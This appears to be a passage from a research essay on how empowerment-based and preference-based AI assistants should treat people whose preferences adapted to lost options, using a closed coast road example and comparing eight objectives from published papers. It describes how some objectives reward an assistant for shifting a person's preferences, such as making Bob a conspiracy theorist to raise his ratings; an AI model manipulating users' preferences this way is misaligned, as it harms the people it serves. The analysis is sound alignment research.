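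A designer could add a label to the assistant's description of the state that records who closed the road. The label alone would still leave both people with 1 bit, because it has the same value wherever the person goes today and so gives no information about their action. It would matter only if the designer also added a rule that uses it, such as not counting options that the person chose to close. An assistant with that rule would gain nothing by returning the travel pass, but the rule comes from a judgement about commitments, not from the measure.

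*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that a similar problem affects objectives based on preferences. In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and the assistant doing nothing at 10. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown more of them at 100 and the assistant doing nothing at −100.

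In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she is glad of them and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with Bob's original view and Diana's later one, but no rule that uses only the ratings can match both judgements.

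### Whether the person would have agreed

A record of who closed the option does not always show whether they chose freely. For example, a relative may have pressured the person in case 4 into giving up the travel pass. A better test might be whether the person would have agreed to the narrowing of their options just before it happened. The person in case 4 and the couple who wanted a child would have agreed, but the person in case 1 would not have agreed to the landslide.

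Cannell reasons similarly about a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. The man would have wanted someone to prevent the accident, so Cannell argues that an AI aligned with the man should side with his earlier self.

This test doesn't work for someone who grew up in the valley after the landslide and never thought of going to the coast, because there was no earlier time when they wanted the road open.

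Always siding with the earlier self would prevent people from changing their minds. In the opening example of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant always followed her latest request, she could never commit herself to anything. An assistant that maximised the number of meals within her reach would order the fast food, but only because that adds another meal, so it would do the same if she had never changed her mind.

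### Asking for the reason

People usually know about their own commitments, so an assistant can look for them by asking. In case 4, the person can explain that they gave up the pass because of the casinos, and whoever issued the pass may have a record of the arrangement. In case 1, if Colburn is right, the person cannot give the true explanation and might say instead that the coast is overrated. Asking "Why don't you go to the coast?" may therefore reveal more than asking "Would you like to go?"

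The assistant can then check the answer against dates. If someone says the coast always bored them but they went every week until the landslide closed the road, their preference has probably adapted to losing access, whereas if they stopped going a year before the landslide, it probably hasn't.

Elster also noticed that adaptation tends to go further than the closure requires. Suppose the person also used to visit a lake that is still open, but stopped because it reminds them of the coast. With the library, the market and the lake in reach, their empowerment is 1.58 bits, but their effective empowerment is 1 bit. An assistant might notice this gap and ask about the lake. The gap proves little, though, since it would be the same if the person simply found the lake dull. Colburn treats this overshooting as a tendency of adaptation, not as part of its definition.

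Explanations can also mislead, because people forget why they made an arrangement, invent reasons for their habits, or describe as their own choice something another person pushed them into. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which the wording and order of questions changed the preferences people expressed. In a classic experiment, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the probabilities were identical. The paper concludes that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. An assistant that asks "Don't you miss the coast?" is therefore influencing the preference it is trying to measure.

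### Reopening the option and watching

An assistant could also clear the road, tell the person it is open and see whether they use it. If the road was never closed, the assistant could describe the coast instead. Either result has several possible explanations.

| Situation | If the person goes | If the person stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: adapted to a closure | They have regained interest, or are curious | Their preference has changed too much for an open road to matter |
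| Case 2: forgot an open option | They needed only a reminder | They have now considered the coast and declined |
| Case 3: declined an open option | They have changed their mind | They still don't want to go |
| Case 4: closed the option on purpose | They may have gone back to gambling | They have kept their commitment without the barrier |

Suppose an assistant meets people who score 1 bit on all three measures. Half have adapted to a closure, and the other half have made a commitment. The assistant reopens the routes for everyone, and within a month 40% of the adapted people and 20% of the committed people go back. If a person goes back, the probability that their preference had adapted rises from 50% to 67%. If they stay away, it falls to 43%. This is weak evidence, and to get it the assistant has helped one in five of the committed people return to what they were avoiding. The test is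 informative only if the two groups go back at different rates.

People with adapted preferences may stay away from the coast after the road reopens because they still don't want to go, or because they doubt the road will stay open. Sen's account of people who give up hope because they fear disappointment suggests that some would rather not start wanting the coast again. Others may stay away because the friends who used to go with them have found other things to do. An assistant that took a month without visits as proof of a free choice would treat the people whose preferences have adapted most as the least in need of help.

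The test is less risky if the assistant looks for a commitment first. Clearing a landslide does the person little harm even if they never use the road, so the assistant doesn't need to prove that their preference has adapted before starting. Returning a travel pass can do serious harm, so the assistant should ask first. If it had only the scores, it would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

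### When the test changes the preference

Even if the person goes back to the coast and loves it, this does not show that they had wanted to go all along. An assistant that repeatedly takes someone to a place might give them a taste for it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A person whose interest in the coast has faded may well have weak preferences about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* likewise assumes, in one of its simulated settings, that doing a task makes a person enjoy it more.

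For comparison, the assistant could offer the person trips to the coast and to another pleasant place they had never visited or lost access to. If they come to like both equally quickly, the trips themselves may explain the change. If they come to like the coast much faster, an old preference may be returning, although familiarity could have the same effect.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines an assistant as influencing a person's preferences if they develop differently from how they would have if the assistant had done nothing. By this definition, clearing the coast road counts as influence if it revives the person's interest, but leaving it blocked does not, even though the landslide continues to shape what the person wants.

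The same paper compares eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences can change. The objectives differ in which of the user's preferences they use to judge each outcome. None was designed for the coast road, but a small example shows what an assistant would recommend under each one.

Suppose the assistant arrives after the person has adapted and now rates a day at the library at 10 and a day at the coast at 8. If the assistant clears the road, the person's old taste soon returns, the two ratings swap, and they go to the coast every day. If it does nothing, they go to the library every day. In both cases they rate each day at 10. Comparing the outcomes this way assumes that ratings made at different times use the same scale, and it ignores the short transition.

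| Objective | Preference that judges each day | Should the assistant clear the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person holds that day | No gain: 10 a day either way |
| Final reward | The one they hold at the end | No gain: 10 a day either way |
| Initial reward | The one they hold when the assistant arrives | No: 8 a day instead of 10 |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would hold if the assistant did nothing | No: 8 a day instead of 10 |
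| Constrained real-time reward | The one they hold that day, but the assistant may not influence preferences | No: clearing the road would influence them |
| Myopic reward | Today's, for today only | No gain today |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers choose | Yes, if they choose the preference from before the landslide |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may do worse than if the assistant did nothing | No: the adapted preference would do worse |

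Only the privileged reward gives the assistant a reason to clear the road, and it does so only if the designers have already decided that the original preference should count. The ratings are deliberately even, and different ones would change some answers. For example, if the person rated the coast at 12 once their interest returned, the real-time and final rewards would also favour clearing the road.

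But turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would also increase the real-time reward. Over three steps, his ratings for the theories add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing would give 30. The objective rewards changing someone's preferences if the change raises their satisfaction, whether it restores an old taste or creates a harmful one.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, and it handles case 4 well. If the person who gave up the pass expects to be worse off with it back, the assistant must not return it. In case 1, however, the person's adapted preference can block the action that would reverse it. Clearing the road would pass the test if the person were indifferent between the library and the coast, but even a slight preference for the library rules it out.

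*Constructive Alignment* proposes letting an assistant influence a person's preferences within two limits, one on the change at each step and another on the total change over time. Both changes are measured against a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would do.

The paper acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. In the coast road example, the road stays closed without intervention, so restoring the person's old preference counts against the influence budget, while their continuing adaptation does not. If the designers instead use the open road as the baseline, restoring the preference brings the person closer to it. The choice of baseline matters more than the size of the influence budget.

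The same paper also proposes checking whether people endorse what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. This could catch changes that they later regret. But a person who has fully adapted to the landslide may endorse a life without the coast, and a person who went back may endorse the trips, so their approval would not show which outcome the assistant should have aimed for.

An assistant that maximised channel capacity, or individual power with equal goal weights, would clear the road without anyone having to decide which preference should count. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a narrower role for empowerment, in which an assistant gives more weight to keeping options open when it is less certain what the person wants. This seems a better fit for the couple and the person in case 4, who have made their wishes clear. It is riskier in case 1, where the person may seem just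 as certain because their preference has adapted. The paper adds that an assistant can't assess empowerment from the outside world alone, since its actions also affect what people believe and want.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of the experiments with empowerment-based assistants by Du, Franzmeyer, Ellis, Yang, or Heitzig and Potham and their colleagues included a person who gave up a goal because it was out of reach. Neither did the tests in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. These results therefore don't show how a trained assistant would treat someone with an adapted preference.

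A first test could simulate two people in the grid of movable blocks. One would have lost interest in a corner after finding it blocked for a long time. The other would have asked for the blocks because they wanted to stay out of that corner. Both would behave the same way by the time the assistant arrived.

An assistant that maximised channel capacity should clear the corner for both of them. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment should have no reason to clear it for either if it learned only from recordings made after the change. The researchers could then give the assistants a record of who placed the blocks and see whether any of them learned to use it. The researchers would need to reward the right decision in each case, because the record alone would not change channel capacity or effective empowerment.

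Such a simulation would depend on its assumptions about how quickly people lose interest and whether they regain it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* assumes that the designers know how preferences change, but acknowledges that in practice they would have to learn this. Experimenters can't reasonably take away something people value and wait for them to stop wanting it, but they could follow people who lose an option for other reasons, such as the passengers of a bus line that closes temporarily. Asking the passengers what they want before, during and after the closure would show how many lose interest and how many of those regain it.
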